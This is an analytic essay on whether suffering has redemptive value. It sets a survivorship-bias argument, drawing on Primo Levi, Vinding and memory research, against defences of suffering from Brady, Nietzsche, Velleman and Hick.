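# Does Suffering Have Redemptive Value? Suffering-Focused Ethics and the Survivorship-Bias Argument

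## The claim that suffering has value, and the argument against it

The idea that suffering can be good for people is old and widespread. It appears in religious teaching, moral philosophy and everyday advice, usually as the thought that hardship builds character, deepens art or gives a life meaning. A redemptive claim is a claim that some good makes the suffering worthwhile, whether the suffering causes that good, forms part of it, or takes on a meaning later. According to the survivorship-bias argument, most people who make redemptive claims went through limited hardship and came out of it well enough to tell a good story, so their experience is a poor guide to the worst suffering. Parts of this argument appear in the literature of suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that give special priority to reducing suffering.

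Three cases show the difficulty. A runner finishes a set of hard intervals with burning legs and lungs, and will do the same again later in the week. A second person has had untreated depression for two years, sleeps badly, has stopped seeing friends and doesn't know whether the depression will ever lift. A third is dying of cancer in a hospital that has no morphine, and is in so much pain that they can think about little else.

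The claim that suffering makes us stronger is almost literally true of a runner, whose body adapts to the training load. The runner also chose the training, can stop it, and rests between sessions. The claim needs a good deal of evidence when applied to a person with depression, because the illness can wear down the capacities that growth would draw on, such as concentration, hope, and interest in other people. It is hard to see what the claim could mean for a dying person, who has no later period in which to be strong.

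Popular defenders of the claim often recognise that it has limits. India's *Suffering Can Make You A Better Person, If You Let It* suggests that adversity can improve a person and bring more meaning to life, but first grants that genuine trauma and intense suffering can be debilitating, and mentions war veterans who can no longer sleep or function. This limit is easily left out, as when Quillette's *Does Suffering Provide Meaning and Purpose in Life?* (2021), a reply to another article by India, summarises the position as the view that some suffering is unavoidable, but more of it may benefit someone able to understand its advantages. That version sets no upper limit on the suffering, so a reader could apply it to the runner or to the patient without morphine.

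### What counts as suffering

In *Suffering and Moral Responsibility*, Mayerfeld (1999) defines suffering as feeling bad overall at a given moment. Mayerfeld takes this to be an objective psychological condition that one can measure and compare between people, though never easily. Vinding (2020), in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, adopts the same definition and emphasizes the word "overall". An experience that contains pain or bittersweet sorrow can still be agreeable on the whole, in which case it has an aversive component but the person is not suffering. Vinding suspects that people underestimate suffering partly because they confuse it with these aversive components.

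A runner whose legs burn during a session that feels exhilarating is therefore not suffering. But the runner may well feel bad overall in the last thirty seconds of the last interval, and those seconds count as suffering because the definition applies moment by moment. That seems right, because a critic who ruled that useful hardship is never really suffering would win the dispute only by definition. In *Why We Should Be Experientialists about Suffering*, Brady objects to a roughly similar claim by Tyler Tate, that the pain a child needs in order to grow up well is not suffering. Brady's counterexample is grief, which is plainly suffering even though mourning someone you loved is part of a good life.

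Brady also disputes Mayerfeld's definition, arguing that introspection reveals no single feeling common to everything we call suffering. On Brady's account, a person suffers when they have an unpleasant feeling and want it not to be occurring. Other philosophers tie suffering to damage to a person's agency or flourishing, felt or unfelt. These definitions can disagree in borderline cases. For example, a runner who welcomes the burn does not suffer on Brady's account, however unpleasant the burn is. The other two people suffer on any of these definitions. This report uses the overall-feeling definition from here on, mainly because it distinguishes a painful moment in a good experience from a bad state.

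Suffering is severe when it is intense or lasting enough to take over a person's life or mind. Knutsson and Vinding, in their introduction to suffering-focused ethics, give the example of someone who has just lost an entire family to murder, and add that far more gruesome things happen. Extreme suffering is the worst kind of severe suffering, which a person finds unbearable while it lasts. Vinding calls suffering unbearable when the sufferer cannot consent to it even when trying their hardest. Depression usually becomes severe by lasting a long time and disrupting daily life, although it too can become unbearable. The patient without morphine may be in extreme suffering for hours at a time. The boundaries between these categories are not sharp, but the runner's suffering is far from severe.

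### Suffering-focused ethics

Brian Tomasik coined the term "suffering-focused ethics", and Vinding uses it for a range of views that give reducing suffering the highest priority, or close to it, but differ on much else. These views usually focus mainly on severe suffering rather than discomfort. Knutsson and Vinding hold that a view can be more or less suffering-focused.

Strong negative utilitarianism, the most extreme of the suffering-focused views, holds that the right act is the one that leaves the least total suffering, and that nothing else matters for its own sake. The runner's personal best then matters only through its effects on suffering, for instance if training keeps low moods away. Weaker priority views let happiness and other goods count in their own right but generally give more weight to relieving suffering. Someone with such a view can value the personal best and still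 think that a city with money for either a running track or a supply of morphine should buy the morphine.

Other suffering-focused views do not rely solely on adding up consequences, and some do not add them up at all. Some philosophers treat reducing suffering as a central duty, alongside other duties and rights that protect life and autonomy. Some focus on character, especially compassion. Ragnar Ohlsson, in a 1979 dissertation that Knutsson and Vinding describe, defended an absolute ban on benefiting people whose lives are already acceptable if it means someone else's death, unbearable suffering or degradation. Others give suffering priority in politics and public policy but leave people freer in private life.

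Proponents of suffering-focused ethics can accept the hardship a runner chooses. Vinding repeatedly says that giving priority to reducing suffering is compatible with valuing happiness, meaningful and virtuous lives, and the achievement of one's goals. Strong negative utilitarians deny that these things have value in themselves, but they are only one group of proponents, and even they do not object to chosen hardship that prevents worse suffering later. Proponents disagree about whether any of these goods can outweigh severe suffering.

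The survivorship-bias argument is about evidence and does not depend on any of these views. A classical utilitarian, who thinks that enough happiness can make up for any amount of suffering, could accept every step of it. But if severe suffering has moral priority, as suffering-focused ethics holds, then a mistaken belief that it does people good is especially serious, because somebody may act on it when deciding how much effort to put into obtaining morphine.

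### Survivorship bias

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by the members who passed some filter. Cicero gives an ancient example in *On the Nature of the Gods*. Someone shows Diagoras of Melos, a notorious unbeliever, paintings of people who had escaped shipwreck, as proof that the gods look after human beings. Diagoras replies that far more people drowned, and there are no pictures of them. Each picture may be accurate, but the collection still misleads anyone who takes it for a record of what happens to people in storms.

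It is easier to notice that a record leaves out cases than to work out what those cases would show. The best-known modern example concerns the statistician Abraham Wald and American bombers in the Second World War. In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman finds very little evidence for the dramatic details of the popular story but confirms its core from a note by Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis. The military wanted to protect the parts of the aircraft that showed the most hits on returning planes. Wald assumed, on good evidence, that enemy fire struck all parts evenly, so a part with few holes on the returning planes was probably one where a hit brought the plane down. Without that assumption, he could have known from the pattern of holes only that the record was incomplete, not which way it was skewed.

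People already make the same complaint about praise of hardship at work. The Ethics Centre's *Survivor bias* describes senior leaders, many of them women in male-dominated fields, who treat late nights and personal sacrifice as marks of honour and come to expect the same of younger staff. One says they are proud of past struggles because "it's made me who I am today". That may well be true, but the colleagues who burned out or left under the same pressure are not in the senior ranks to give their side. The hardship is also bounded, however real, meaning that it is limited in intensity and time and the person can recover from it or withdraw.

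### The argument in outline

Put in order, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Praise of suffering rests largely on testimony, that is, on what people say about hardship they have been through.
2. Severity and outcome filter that testimony. The worse the suffering was, and the worse it ended, the less likely it is that anyone hears an account of it.
3. The testimony that passes the filter is mostly about bounded hardship.
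4. Testimony that is mostly about bounded hardship does not support conclusions about severe suffering.

Therefore the usual praise of suffering gives little or no support to the claim that severe suffering is worthwhile.

The second premise draws on two observations. Vinding observes that when people share failure and misery in public, it is usually past misery, which they now recall from a comfortable position and can work into a story of eventual success. People are less willing to talk about misery that led nowhere, and audiences find it less interesting. The other observation comes from Primo Levi, the chemist and writer who survived Auschwitz, who wrote, "We, the survivors, are not the true witnesses". James quotes this line in *Primo Levi's Last Will and Testament* while explaining that the typical prisoner did not get out alive.

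The survivorship-bias argument removes one support for the redemptive claim but does not show that the claim is false. Some of the people nobody hears from may have gained something from their suffering. Arguing that they did not requires an independent reason, like the one Wald had, to think that the missing cases differ from the recorded ones. For severe suffering, that means looking directly at untreated illness and unrelieved pain.

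Each premise could also be wrong. The premise about testimony fails if there is good evidence for the benefits of suffering that doesn't depend on survivors' stories. Psychologists could provide it by testing people before and after a traumatic event, instead of asking them afterwards how much they have grown. A theodicy, which justifies suffering as part of a good or divinely ordered world, may rest on scripture or philosophical reasoning. Brady argues from the functions of suffering, without relying on memoirs, that pain keeps our attention on bodily damage more effectively than a mere belief about the damage would, and that remorse moves wrongdoers to make amends. This argument applies only to pain and remorse in the right circumstances, and Brady treats chronic pain separately.

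The argument assumes that we hear less from people whose suffering was most severe or ended badly. This is an empirical claim, and the effect could be weaker than Vinding supposes or partly reversed, since books about disaster also sell. Vinding looks for biases that would lead people to overstate suffering and finds some. Depressed people tend to overestimate the chance of misfortune, and they perceive other people's emotions more negatively than most observers do. Vinding judges such biases few and weak compared with those that hide suffering. Evidence that people in lasting misery speak and find an audience as readily as people who have recovered would refute the premise that we hear less from them.

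A strong filter might still let through many severe cases, such as Levi's, since Auschwitz was not a bounded hardship. The Conversation's *70 years on, Primo Levi's If This Is a Man* explains that Levi thought the survivors' distance from the very bottom made their testimony more urgent and did not invalidate it. His own testimony hardly praises suffering. But if a defender of the redemptive claim could assemble many survivors of torture, bereavement or grave illness who say that what they went through was worth it, the sample would no longer be mostly bounded hardship. A critic would then have to answer what these witnesses say, and could not simply point out that other sufferers are absent.

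Extrapolating from limited hardship to severe suffering goes beyond the sample, but it would be sound if the process by which limited hardship helps people kept working as the suffering grew worse. A defender would need to identify that process and show that it still works without its usual conditions. For the runner, those conditions include rest between sessions and the freedom to stop, which neither the person with depression nor the dying patient has.

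## State exactly which good suffering is supposed to bring

Someone who says "my illness made me kinder" could mean at least five different things. Each has its own defence in philosophy or theology, and some are meant to cover much worse suffering than others. From roughly the most modest to the most ambitious, they are:

1. Suffering is a signal. It draws attention to something wrong and moves the person to deal with it, as when a patient feels remorse after snapping at a nurse and apologises.
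2. Suffering causes good traits. Months of depending on other people leave the patient readier to help, and the readiness outlasts the illness.
3. Suffering is part of a good. The patient's new kindness consists partly in being hurt when someone else is hurt.
4. Suffering is material for a better life story. The patient later retrains as a nurse, and the illness becomes the start of a career.
5. Suffering serves a divine or cosmic purpose. God allowed the illness so that the patient's soul could grow, perhaps in a life after this one.

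These versions need different evidence. A psychologist could test whether illness tends to make people kinder, but not whether God intended it to.

Michael Brady's book *Suffering and Virtue* (2018) is a secular defence that combines the signal, cause and part versions. Stonestreet (2019) summarises its main argument in a review also titled *Suffering and Virtue*. Virtues lead people to respond correctly to their circumstances. Some circumstances are inevitably bad, and the correct response to a bad circumstance is to suffer. A virtuous person must therefore suffer sometimes, and if virtues make a life good, suffering is part of a good life.

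Even if every step holds, the argument shows only that good people suffer when bad things happen, not that the bad things are worth having. Grief may be the right response to a death, but the mourner would still give it up to have the dead person back. Stonestreet similarly wonders whether a world that never needed compassion would be better than ours, and suspects that its inhabitants would not be recognisably human.

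### Suffering as a signal

The step from bad circumstances to suffering needs the most support, because a person could simply judge that something is bad and act on that judgement. Brady (2021) argues in *Precis of Suffering and Virtue* that pain and remorse "outperform feasible competitors", such as mere belief, in the functions they serve. Brady calls the disposition to feel pain a faculty virtue, meaning an excellence of one of our natural systems, roughly as sharp eyesight is. Pain still feels bad, but Brady holds that something bad in itself can belong to a relation that is good in itself, because it fits its object, as remorse fits a real wrong.

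The signal version is true of a particular pain only if the pain tracks real damage, the person can do something about that damage, and the pain works better than anything else that could have done the same job. These conditions allow pain of any intensity, since the agony of a burn gets a hand off a stove very quickly, but they limit its duration. A cancer patient without morphine, for example, already knows that something is wrong and can do nothing more about it.

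Brady accepts a limit of this kind. Snow (2021), in *How Good is Suffering?*, quotes Brady's view that it is implausible to associate chronic suffering, such as arthritis or depression, with any excellence of our physical or emotional make-up. In *Response to Commentators on Suffering and Virtue* (2021), Brady says that the pain people feel under oppression or in a pandemic is still a fitting response and so has some value, but that the badness of the suffering outweighs that value.

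### Suffering as a cause of good traits

Brady thinks that suffering with no value as a signal, such as that of chronic illness, can still help to produce virtues. These include virtues of strength, such as patience and courage, and virtues of vulnerability, such as humility, adaptability and intimacy, as well as compassion and wisdom. The claim is that suffering is necessary for these traits but not sufficient. In the passage Snow quotes, Brady says that without suffering we would be very unlikely to cope well with the disruption that serious illness brings, but does not say that serious illness will necessarily promote virtue. Part of the promised benefit, then, is being better equipped for further suffering, which is worth less to someone who could have avoided that further suffering too.

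The most detailed mechanism concerns wisdom. Brady (2019) argues in *Why Suffering Is Essential to Wisdom* that negative emotion keeps our attention on an event until we understand more precisely what was bad about it. Bad events also make people look for explanations and try to fit what happened into their life story, much more than good events do. Brady cites three studies by Weststrate and Glück that link wisdom to this kind of exploratory reflection on difficult experiences, and concludes that suffering is necessary for wisdom. That conclusion seems too strong, because the link suggests that reflection helps people who have had hardship but leaves open whether people can become wise without much hardship.

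Amy Coplan and Heather Battaly press this point in a commentary to which Brady replies. Following Aristotle, they argue that the best character education involves no suffering. They think children can learn to love what is good and hate what is bad through games, singing, poetry and physical training, with some struggle and discomfort. Brady finds this unrealistic and asks whether such children would not suffer when they saw another child bullied or when a parent died. Presumably they would, but a child who is upset by bullying already cares about the victim, so the example shows good character leading to suffering at least as clearly as it shows the reverse.

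Coplan and Battaly also suggest that someone might examine their own behaviour for hidden racism out of curiosity, or because they want to be a better person, without being pushed by suffering. Brady concedes that the claim about knowledge should perhaps cover only our understanding of bad things, but adds that curiosity is itself partly frustration at not knowing. That may be so, but if frustration counts as suffering, wisdom requires very little suffering.

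Snow worries that some suffering damages the traits it is supposed to build. In the film *Cool Hand Luke*, a prison commandant makes a prisoner dig a hole, fill it in and dig it again to break his character. Snow argues that people who find their suffering meaningless and beyond their control will probably sink into apathy, despair or resentment. Brady grants that meaningless suffering may well be more likely to undermine strength, but replies that people sometimes find meaning in it later, after a period of growth. Brady also suggests, more speculatively, that the greatest strength may require meaningless suffering.

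The causal version is true only if people end up with more of the trait than they would have had otherwise. How often this happens is a question for psychology. Writers on the subject sometimes generalize beyond their evidence. *COVID-19 and Existential Positive Psychology (PP2.0)*, an editorial, treats disease, trauma and the fear of death as kinds of suffering and says that suffering can increase resilience. But one finding it cites in support, the "steeling effect", concerns moderate stressors early in life. That finding fits the runner's intervals better than it fits two years of untreated depression.

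### Suffering as part of a good

Suffering that causes a good is easy to confuse with suffering that is part of it, because in both cases one can say that the good "needs" the suffering. In *Attitudes to suffering*, Janaway separates them with a test from the philosopher G. E. Moore, which considers what would happen to the good if the laws of nature allowed us to remove the suffering. If the suffering was only a cause, the good would survive intact, as when a patient gets the benefit of a painful operation from a painless pill. If the suffering was a part, the good would disappear with it. Compassion is a plausible example of the second case, since a person who helps a distressed friend without being troubled by the distress is useful but arguably not compassionate.

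Some of the usual examples require difficulty more than suffering. Bernard Reginster, interpreting Nietzsche, argues that anyone who values overcoming resistance must also value the resistance, as with Beethoven's struggle to break with traditional harmony. Janaway doubts that this extends to bereavement, torture, psychosis or chronic illness. "Challenging" is an inadequate word for such things, and they are not part of anything the person is trying to do. Cancer pain, for example, is not part of a patient's project in the way that burning legs are part of a runner's achievement.

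Nietzsche himself made much larger claims, calling the discipline of suffering "the sole cause of every enhancement in humanity so far" in *Beyond Good and Evil*. In a more careful passage in *The Gay Science*, he attacks people who rush to help for knowing nothing of what a misfortune is doing in the sufferer's inner life, where it may be healing old wounds or opening up new needs. Janaway thinks Nietzsche is rejecting the principle that removing someone's suffering always benefits them. Anyone who applied that principle to themselves would be treating comfort and safety as the whole of well-being, whereas Nietzsche thinks well-being includes growth. By growth he seems to mean a greater capacity to make sense of one's experience, along with a sense of power.

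In *On What Matters*, Derek Parfit held that all suffering is bad in itself, both for the sufferer and impersonally, in the sense that we have reason not to want it. He thought that well-informed people who reasoned carefully would come to agree on such truths. Nietzsche seemed to be an exception, so Parfit tried to show that he did not really disagree. Parfit claimed that Nietzsche, under the pressure of his own illness, tried to believe that suffering is not bad but did not truly believe it. In other passages, Parfit took Nietzsche to mean only that suffering can have good effects, which is compatible with its being bad in itself.

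Janaway replies that suffering is part of the growth and not just its cause, because the person grows by interpreting the suffering, mastering it or learning from it. That does not yet refute Parfit, because a good whole can have a bad part. But on Moore's theory a part has the same value in every whole, and Janaway thinks this has the strange result that a life can be worse simply for lacking something that is always bad. Janaway therefore prefers Jonathan Dancy's idea that the value of a part can change from one whole to another. On this view, suffering as such has no fixed value, and we have reason to want it when it gains meaning through growth and reason not to want it when it stays brute and uninterpreted.

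Parfit's defenders could answer that we have reason to want the suffering and growth as a whole, but merely put up with the painful part. It is not obvious who is right. The disagreement is narrower in practice than it looks, because Janaway accepts that many sufferings go unredeemed and that people can die or lose their capacities before any growth begins. Janaway also discusses a person with bipolar disorder who came to value the condition, though beforehand she would have dreaded it and almost certainly tried to prevent it. It became clear only afterwards whether her suffering was the kind she had reason to want. Someone deciding whether to treat an illness does not have that information.

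Nietzsche wrote admiringly of "great suffering", and his rhetoric puts no upper limit on how severe it can be. Janaway's version does have a limit, but it depends on the suffering's meaning and only indirectly on its intensity. Janaway remarks that Nietzsche need not think the agony of grasping a red-hot iron is crucial to a good life.

### Suffering as material for a better life story

In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman (1991) compares two lives whose moments add up to the same amount of well-being. One begins with a deprived childhood and improves, ending in success and a peaceful retirement, while the other begins blissfully and declines into misery in old age. Velleman thinks most people would judge the first life better. If they are right, the value of a life is not just the sum of the well-being in its moments.

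Velleman explains this preference by saying that later events change the meaning of earlier ones. Timing alone does not explain it. A politician offered ten years of success, and told nothing else, might not care whether they came in his thirties or his fifties, but he would care whether they were the culmination of a long struggle. If he won the lottery and retired instead, his situation might improve just as much, but the years of struggle would have been unnecessary.

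Velleman applies this to the familiar advice to learn from misfortune. He thinks a lesson drawn from a misfortune redeems it by giving it a place in the person's progress through life, while a lesson from a book just offsets the loss. If only the lesson counted, a person invited to learn from a tragedy could fairly reply, "No, I think I'll read a book instead." In a second example, ten bad years of marriage are followed by happiness, either because the marriage matures or because the person divorces and marries someone else. The bad years are equally bad in both lives, but in the first they laid the foundation for the later happiness.

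Not everyone shares the preference for a late rise. In *The Trajectory of a Life*, Cahn and Vitrano (2025) describe one academic who has a stellar reputation for many years and another who struggles and becomes a star near retirement. They question whether a preference for the second life is hard to resist, and point out that athletes nearly always have their fame early. Velleman can accept this, because he claims only that the order of events and the relations between them can make a difference.

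The bigger limitation is that Velleman's main comparison holds total well-being fixed. The totals differ when someone decides whether to treat a depression, because leaving it untreated adds many bad moments. Velleman also says that a redeemed misfortune still made the person worse off at the time. His argument therefore supports making something of a past misfortune much more strongly than it supports letting one happen.

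The story version is true only if the later event actually bears on the earlier one; a comforting story is not enough. The National Humanities Center's *Narrative and Personal Good* (2010) explains that the later event must affect what a person can truthfully say when evaluating the earlier one. Velleman's examples include deprivation, professional failure and a bad marriage, and he states no limit on severity. But the person has to live long enough for the later event, and their life story has to remain coherent through the suffering. Düringer (2023), in *Like a Fly Against a Pane of Glass*, draws on the French philosopher Simone Weil to argue that it may not. Weil used the word "affliction" for extreme suffering that combines physical pain, distress of the soul and social degradation. On Düringer's reading, affliction destroys a person's plans, enjoyments and coherent life story, and people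 who want consolation are tempted to fabricate a meaning afterwards.

### Suffering as part of a divine purpose

Weil nevertheless saw great spiritual value in affliction, because she believed it could make a person receptive to God. A redemptive claim that assumes God and an afterlife can apply even to suffering that destroys the sufferer. The best-known modern version is the soul-making theodicy of the theologian John Hick. EBSCO's *Evil and the God of Love by John Hick* summarises it as the view that God permits suffering because souls need it to grow.

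Many people suffer horribly and die without having grown. Hick (1966) addresses this problem in *Evil and the Infinite Future Good*. He argues that if any life is finally wasted, or any suffering finally unredeemed, then either God's love is imperfect or God is not in control. Christians must therefore hold that soul-making continues after death and that every suffering eventually becomes a phase in the fulfilment of God's purpose. In his view, this process ends in a life of unlimited joy, which everyone shares equally rather than receiving as compensation in proportion to injury. Because this good is infinite, it makes any finite suffering on the way to it worthwhile.

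This version covers suffering of every severity, as Hick meant it to. He considers whether memories of agony might spoil heaven, and suggests that universal forgiveness may transfigure them or that a long enough journey may erase them. He also argues that when suffering is so excessive that it seems to serve no purpose, its very mystery helps to form souls.

An endless joy would outweigh any finite suffering, whether or not the suffering helped bring it about. So Hick's appeal to infinity doesn't show that the patient without morphine *needed* those hours of pain. To show that, he has to rely on the claim that souls cannot grow without such pain. Like Brady's claim, this raises the question of whether something milder could bring about the same good.

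The Christian philosopher Marilyn McCord Adams objected to theodicies that explain all evils by one general reason. Her *Horrendous Evils and the Goodness of God* defines horrendous evils as those that give reason to doubt whether the life of a person who suffers or commits them could be a great good to that person on the whole. Her examples include slow starvation, the Nazi death camps, torture that aims to disintegrate the personality, and having to choose which of one's children will live. Theodicies often justify evils as necessary for some good feature of the world, such as the best overall balance of moral good over evil. Adams thinks this explanation would not console a truck driver who has accidentally run over his own child, and would make matters worse by suggesting that God is indifferent to him.

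So a good for the world is not automatically a good for the sufferer. Adams also thinks it is not enough for good to outweigh evil within one life. She distinguishes between balancing off an evil, which means adding a separate good, and defeating it, which means making it part of something that is good as a whole, as an ugly patch of colour can be part of a beautiful painting. Hick avoids part of this objection because he promises the final good to every individual, but he still has to explain how a death camp contributes to it.

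Adams says that we cannot even conceive of a plausible reason why God would permit horrors. She argues only that God could defeat them through intimacy with the person who went through them, much as a mother's presence reassures a two-year-old during heart treatment. On this view the redeeming good comes from God rather than from the suffering, so it gives a believer no grounds for telling a torture victim that torture builds character.

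These theological arguments have little force for anyone who rejects their premises, and accepting them carries a practical risk. *I Desire to Suffer, Lord, because Thou didst Suffer*, an article on the mystic Teresa of Avila, warns that belief in the spiritual benefits of suffering can become a reason not to fight preventable suffering, including social injustice.

### What to ask before accepting a claim

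Stonestreet mainly regrets that Brady's book lacks a developed account of when suffering is valuable and when it isn't. Without one, a reader could mistake someone's depression for an opportunity to develop virtue. No simple rule distinguishes the two cases, but we can ask a person who makes a redemptive claim to make it precise before we look at the evidence. "My illness made me kinder" is a good claim to practise on because it is often sincere and may well be true.

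The claim that illness makes people kinder could mean that it *can*, that it *usually does*, or that people *must* go through something like it to become kind. One genuine case establishes "can". Establishing "usually does" requires also counting the people whom illness left bitter or exhausted and those who died of it. A single kind person who has never been seriously ill refutes "must". Brady's phrase "necessary but not sufficient" is easy to misread here, because a necessary condition may still rarely produce the result. A ticket is necessary for winning a lottery, but almost every ticket loses. Brady is also cautious about the kind of suffering required, saying that virtue would be impossible for creatures like us without suffering "in some forms or others". Childhood grief and ordinary remorse might be enough.

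The speaker should also say who benefits. The neighbour who now gets a weekly visit benefits from the kindness, but the person who was ill did the suffering. Brady would add that being kind is part of living well, so the patient benefits too, which is a reasonable view. The benefit to the neighbour is still separate. It might give someone a reason to volunteer for a hardship, but it is a much weaker reason to leave another person ill.

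People who say an illness made them kinder often compare themselves with how they were before it, which shows at most that they changed. It is more useful to compare the illness with a milder route to the same good, such as caring for a sick relative or having the same illness with prompt treatment. If four months of illness would have taught as much as two years, the lesson did not make the other twenty months worthwhile. A defender may reply that only being ill teaches someone what illness is like. That could be true, but it would leave open how much illness the lesson requires. Velleman's point about the book does not settle this, because it concerns someone who has already had the misfortune and is deciding what to make of it.

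After these questions, the sentence might read, "I was ill for four months, with good treatment, and since then I notice sooner when other people are struggling, which I doubt I would have learned from looking after someone else." It is now a "can" claim about one illness of limited length, with a named benefit and a guess about whether the speaker could have gained it another way. A listener could accept this and still have no reason to think that a brother with untreated depression will benefit from waiting for treatment.

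## Ask who speaks about suffering and who cannot

The person whose four months of illness left them more attentive to others had good treatment, recovered, and can describe what happened. Other people with the same illness may have died, been unable to put the experience into words, or preferred not to talk about it. Memory can also change how past pain seems, and people may tell their stories with the endings that audiences like.

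### The people who died

In his last book, *The Drowned and the Saved*, Primo Levi argued that survivors of the Nazi camps are not the true witnesses, because evasion, skill or luck had kept them from touching bottom. The prisoners who did touch bottom either died or came back unable to describe it. According to The Conversation, 650 people left the Fossoli camp in Italy with Levi for Auschwitz, and three of them came back.

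The further prisoners stayed from the worst of the camps, the more likely they were to live to give evidence. According to the Los Angeles Times' *To Survive Was to Lose the Right to Speak*, Levi thought that prisoners with some privilege were a small minority in the camps "but a potent majority among those who survived". They included political prisoners with experience of resistance, people with a useful trade such as medicine or bricklaying, and clerks and messengers who helped to run the camp. Levi's training as a chemist got him a post at the chemical works next to Auschwitz. The same advantages made it easier to observe and remember, and several of the most detailed histories of the camps came from prisoners who had worked in the camp offices.

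This is a clear case of the survivorship-bias argument. Even if no survivor lied, forgot or picked out the flattering parts, their accounts would still leave out the central experience, because the camps they describe killed the missing witnesses. Wald had to make an assumption about where enemy fire had landed to draw conclusions about the lost bombers, but we know what happened to the people who did not return from Auschwitz. Levi was also arguing against his own authority as a witness, so it is hard to suspect him of special pleading.

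His claim is about what survivors can describe, and drawing a conclusion from it about the value of suffering takes a further step. A survivor may say that the camp taught them something that made their own imprisonment worthwhile, but they cannot say this on behalf of someone who starved to death there, who suffered more and had no later life in which to use the lesson.

Levi rejected such claims even when people made them about him. James recounts that after the war a friend told Levi that Providence had saved him so that he could testify, and Levi called the idea "monstrous". In his first book he was just as hard on Kuhn, a prisoner who thanked God aloud after he was not selected for the gas chambers. Levi's objection resembles Diagoras's remark about the shipwreck paintings, since a Providence that saved Kuhn would have ignored so many others. Centro Primo Levi's *Lagersprache* adds that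 people who mistake the survivor's voice for the victim's can keep seeing the camp as an accident in an otherwise normal world.

Outside the camps, death is less selective in removing people who gained nothing from their suffering. A man dying of cancer may make peace with his brother in his last month, which may matter more to him than anything else that year, and die before anyone outside the family hears of this gain. But the most familiar redemptive claims are that suffering leads to a stronger character or a better life story, and both need time after the suffering. For those goods, death removes far more people who gained nothing than people who gained something.

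### The people who lose the power to speak

Elaine Scarry argued in *The Body in Pain* (1985) that intense physical pain destroys the sufferer's language. Some patients describe something close to this. *Unnecessary dental extractions in patients with Persistent Idiopathic Facial Pain* reports on 12 people with lasting facial pain of no known cause. For six of them the pain acted as a "silencer", so intense that they could not put their thoughts into words, and one could not open their mouth at all. The group is very small, and facial pain may be a special case because talking can itself hurt.

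These patients did eventually talk to researchers, so the loss of speech need not be permanent. But people who speak later are usually suffering less by then. The essay *On suffering* holds that someone in the worst suffering cannot think about it in concepts while it lasts, although that is when they understand its urgency best. A revised version from the Center for Reducing Suffering opens with the writer admitting to being in a comfortable chair in a warm house. Nearly everyone who writes about suffering does so in similar comfort, including those who think it has no value.

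Depression can silence people in other ways. Degerman, in *Silence, depression, and bodily doubt*, discusses work by Louis Sass and Elizabeth Pienkos that links reduced speech in severe depression to being unable to care about expressing oneself, feeling separate from other people, and feeling that one's pain is beyond words. Degerman thinks silence in depression involves a wider range of experiences. Someone who cannot care about expressing themselves is unlikely to write a memoir, fill in a questionnaire, or correct a friend who says that hardship builds character. *On the verge of suicide from a suffering perspective* describes an "often-silent darkness" among patients before they took their own lives.

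Severe suffering doesn't always silence people. Some write about it while it is going on, and Levi began his first book almost as soon as he was home. But people who can still speak often find words inadequate. In The Philosopher, Havi Carel describes illness as chaotic and hard to express, and recommends careful philosophical description in addition to memoirs and patients' own accounts. That could make the surviving accounts richer, though the experiences of people who never gave one would still be missing.

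### Misery that led nowhere

Many living people could talk about their suffering but would rather not. Vinding observes that the misery people share in public is mostly past misery that ended in success. He explains this by our wish to look capable and happy, which also leads us to show our best moments on social media and keep the others back. He quotes Schopenhauer's remark that "what suffers always conceals itself". Optimism about the world in general also reflects well on the speaker, while gloom makes them look like bad company.

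On this account, a person two years into a depression has little to gain from talking about it. They have no success to report, and they risk seeming like a burden if they describe their misery. A person who has recovered can tell the same two years as a story of endurance.

Vinding's explanation is plausible, but the direct evidence is thin. It includes studies that found Twitter users preferred to share positive information, but these studies looked at information in general, not illness. In some places, such as patient forums, people talk because things are going badly. The reluctance probably affects what reaches a general audience more than what sufferers say to each other, so a reader of bestselling memoirs and a reader of a chronic-pain forum could form opposite impressions of the same condition.

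### What memory does to old pain

Levi did not trust memory much, and Aull (2001) notes that the first chapter of *The Drowned and the Saved* deals with its vagaries. Psychologists have since studied one of these in detail, the fading affect bias. Hoehne and Zimprich (2025), in *Evidence for a fading affect bias in subjectively assessed affect changes*, define it as the tendency for feelings attached to bad memories to fade faster and further than those attached to good ones. Researchers usually measure it as the difference between how people say an event felt at the time and how they say it feels now.

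That method relies on memory for the first of the two ratings. Diary studies avoid this because participants record their feelings at the time. *A Fading Affect Bias First* describes diary studies in which feelings faded within the first 12 to 24 hours, and then faded further for unpleasant events than for pleasant ones. According to *Marijuana Consumption and Reactivity Are Positively Associated with the Fading Affect Bias*, the gap stays constant for three months and then grows, and it appears in many cultures. It is also larger for events people have discussed with others, especially when the listener responds. So when someone has told a painful story many times to sympathetic listeners, the pain may have faded more than usual.

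But someone whose feelings about an operation have faded can still know that it was agony. To show that people misjudge past suffering, we need evidence about their judgements. Vinding cites research on "rosy retrospection", in which people rate events more favourably some time afterwards than they did at the time, and Mayerfeld's claim that we underestimate past suffering more the longer ago it was.

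Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) tested what happens when people act on such judgements in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*. They asked 32 male students to put a hand in cold water twice. In the short trial, the students held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds, which is moderately painful. In the long trial, they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the experimenters warmed the water by about one degree. The extra 30 seconds still hurt, though for most students they hurt less. About half an hour into the session, the experimenters told the students to choose one of the trials to repeat.

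Of the 32 students, 22 (69%) chose the long trial, even though it contained all the pain of the short one and more. Throughout both trials, the students adjusted a row of lights to show their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds the average was almost the same in both, at 8.44 and 8.34, and over the last 30 seconds of the long trial it fell by 2.65 points. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 preferred the long trial. The other 11 students split almost evenly. In a repeat of the experiment without the lights, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

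On average, the students judged correctly which trial had lasted longer, but they made little use of this knowledge in choosing. Kahneman and colleagues explain the result by the peak-end rule, in which people judge a past episode mainly by its worst and last moments and give little weight to its length. Two of the researchers had found the same pattern in colonoscopy patients. The procedures lasted between 4 and 69 minutes, and their length made no significant difference to how bad the patients later said the experience had been.

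If this pattern holds for illness, the recovery stories we hear would make ordeals look better than they were, because those ordeals ended well. The people telling them would also give little weight to how long the ordeal lasted, which is a large part of what makes two years of depression severe. But they would give a lot of weight to the worst moment, so the pattern gives us no reason to think they forget that the ordeal had a terrible peak.

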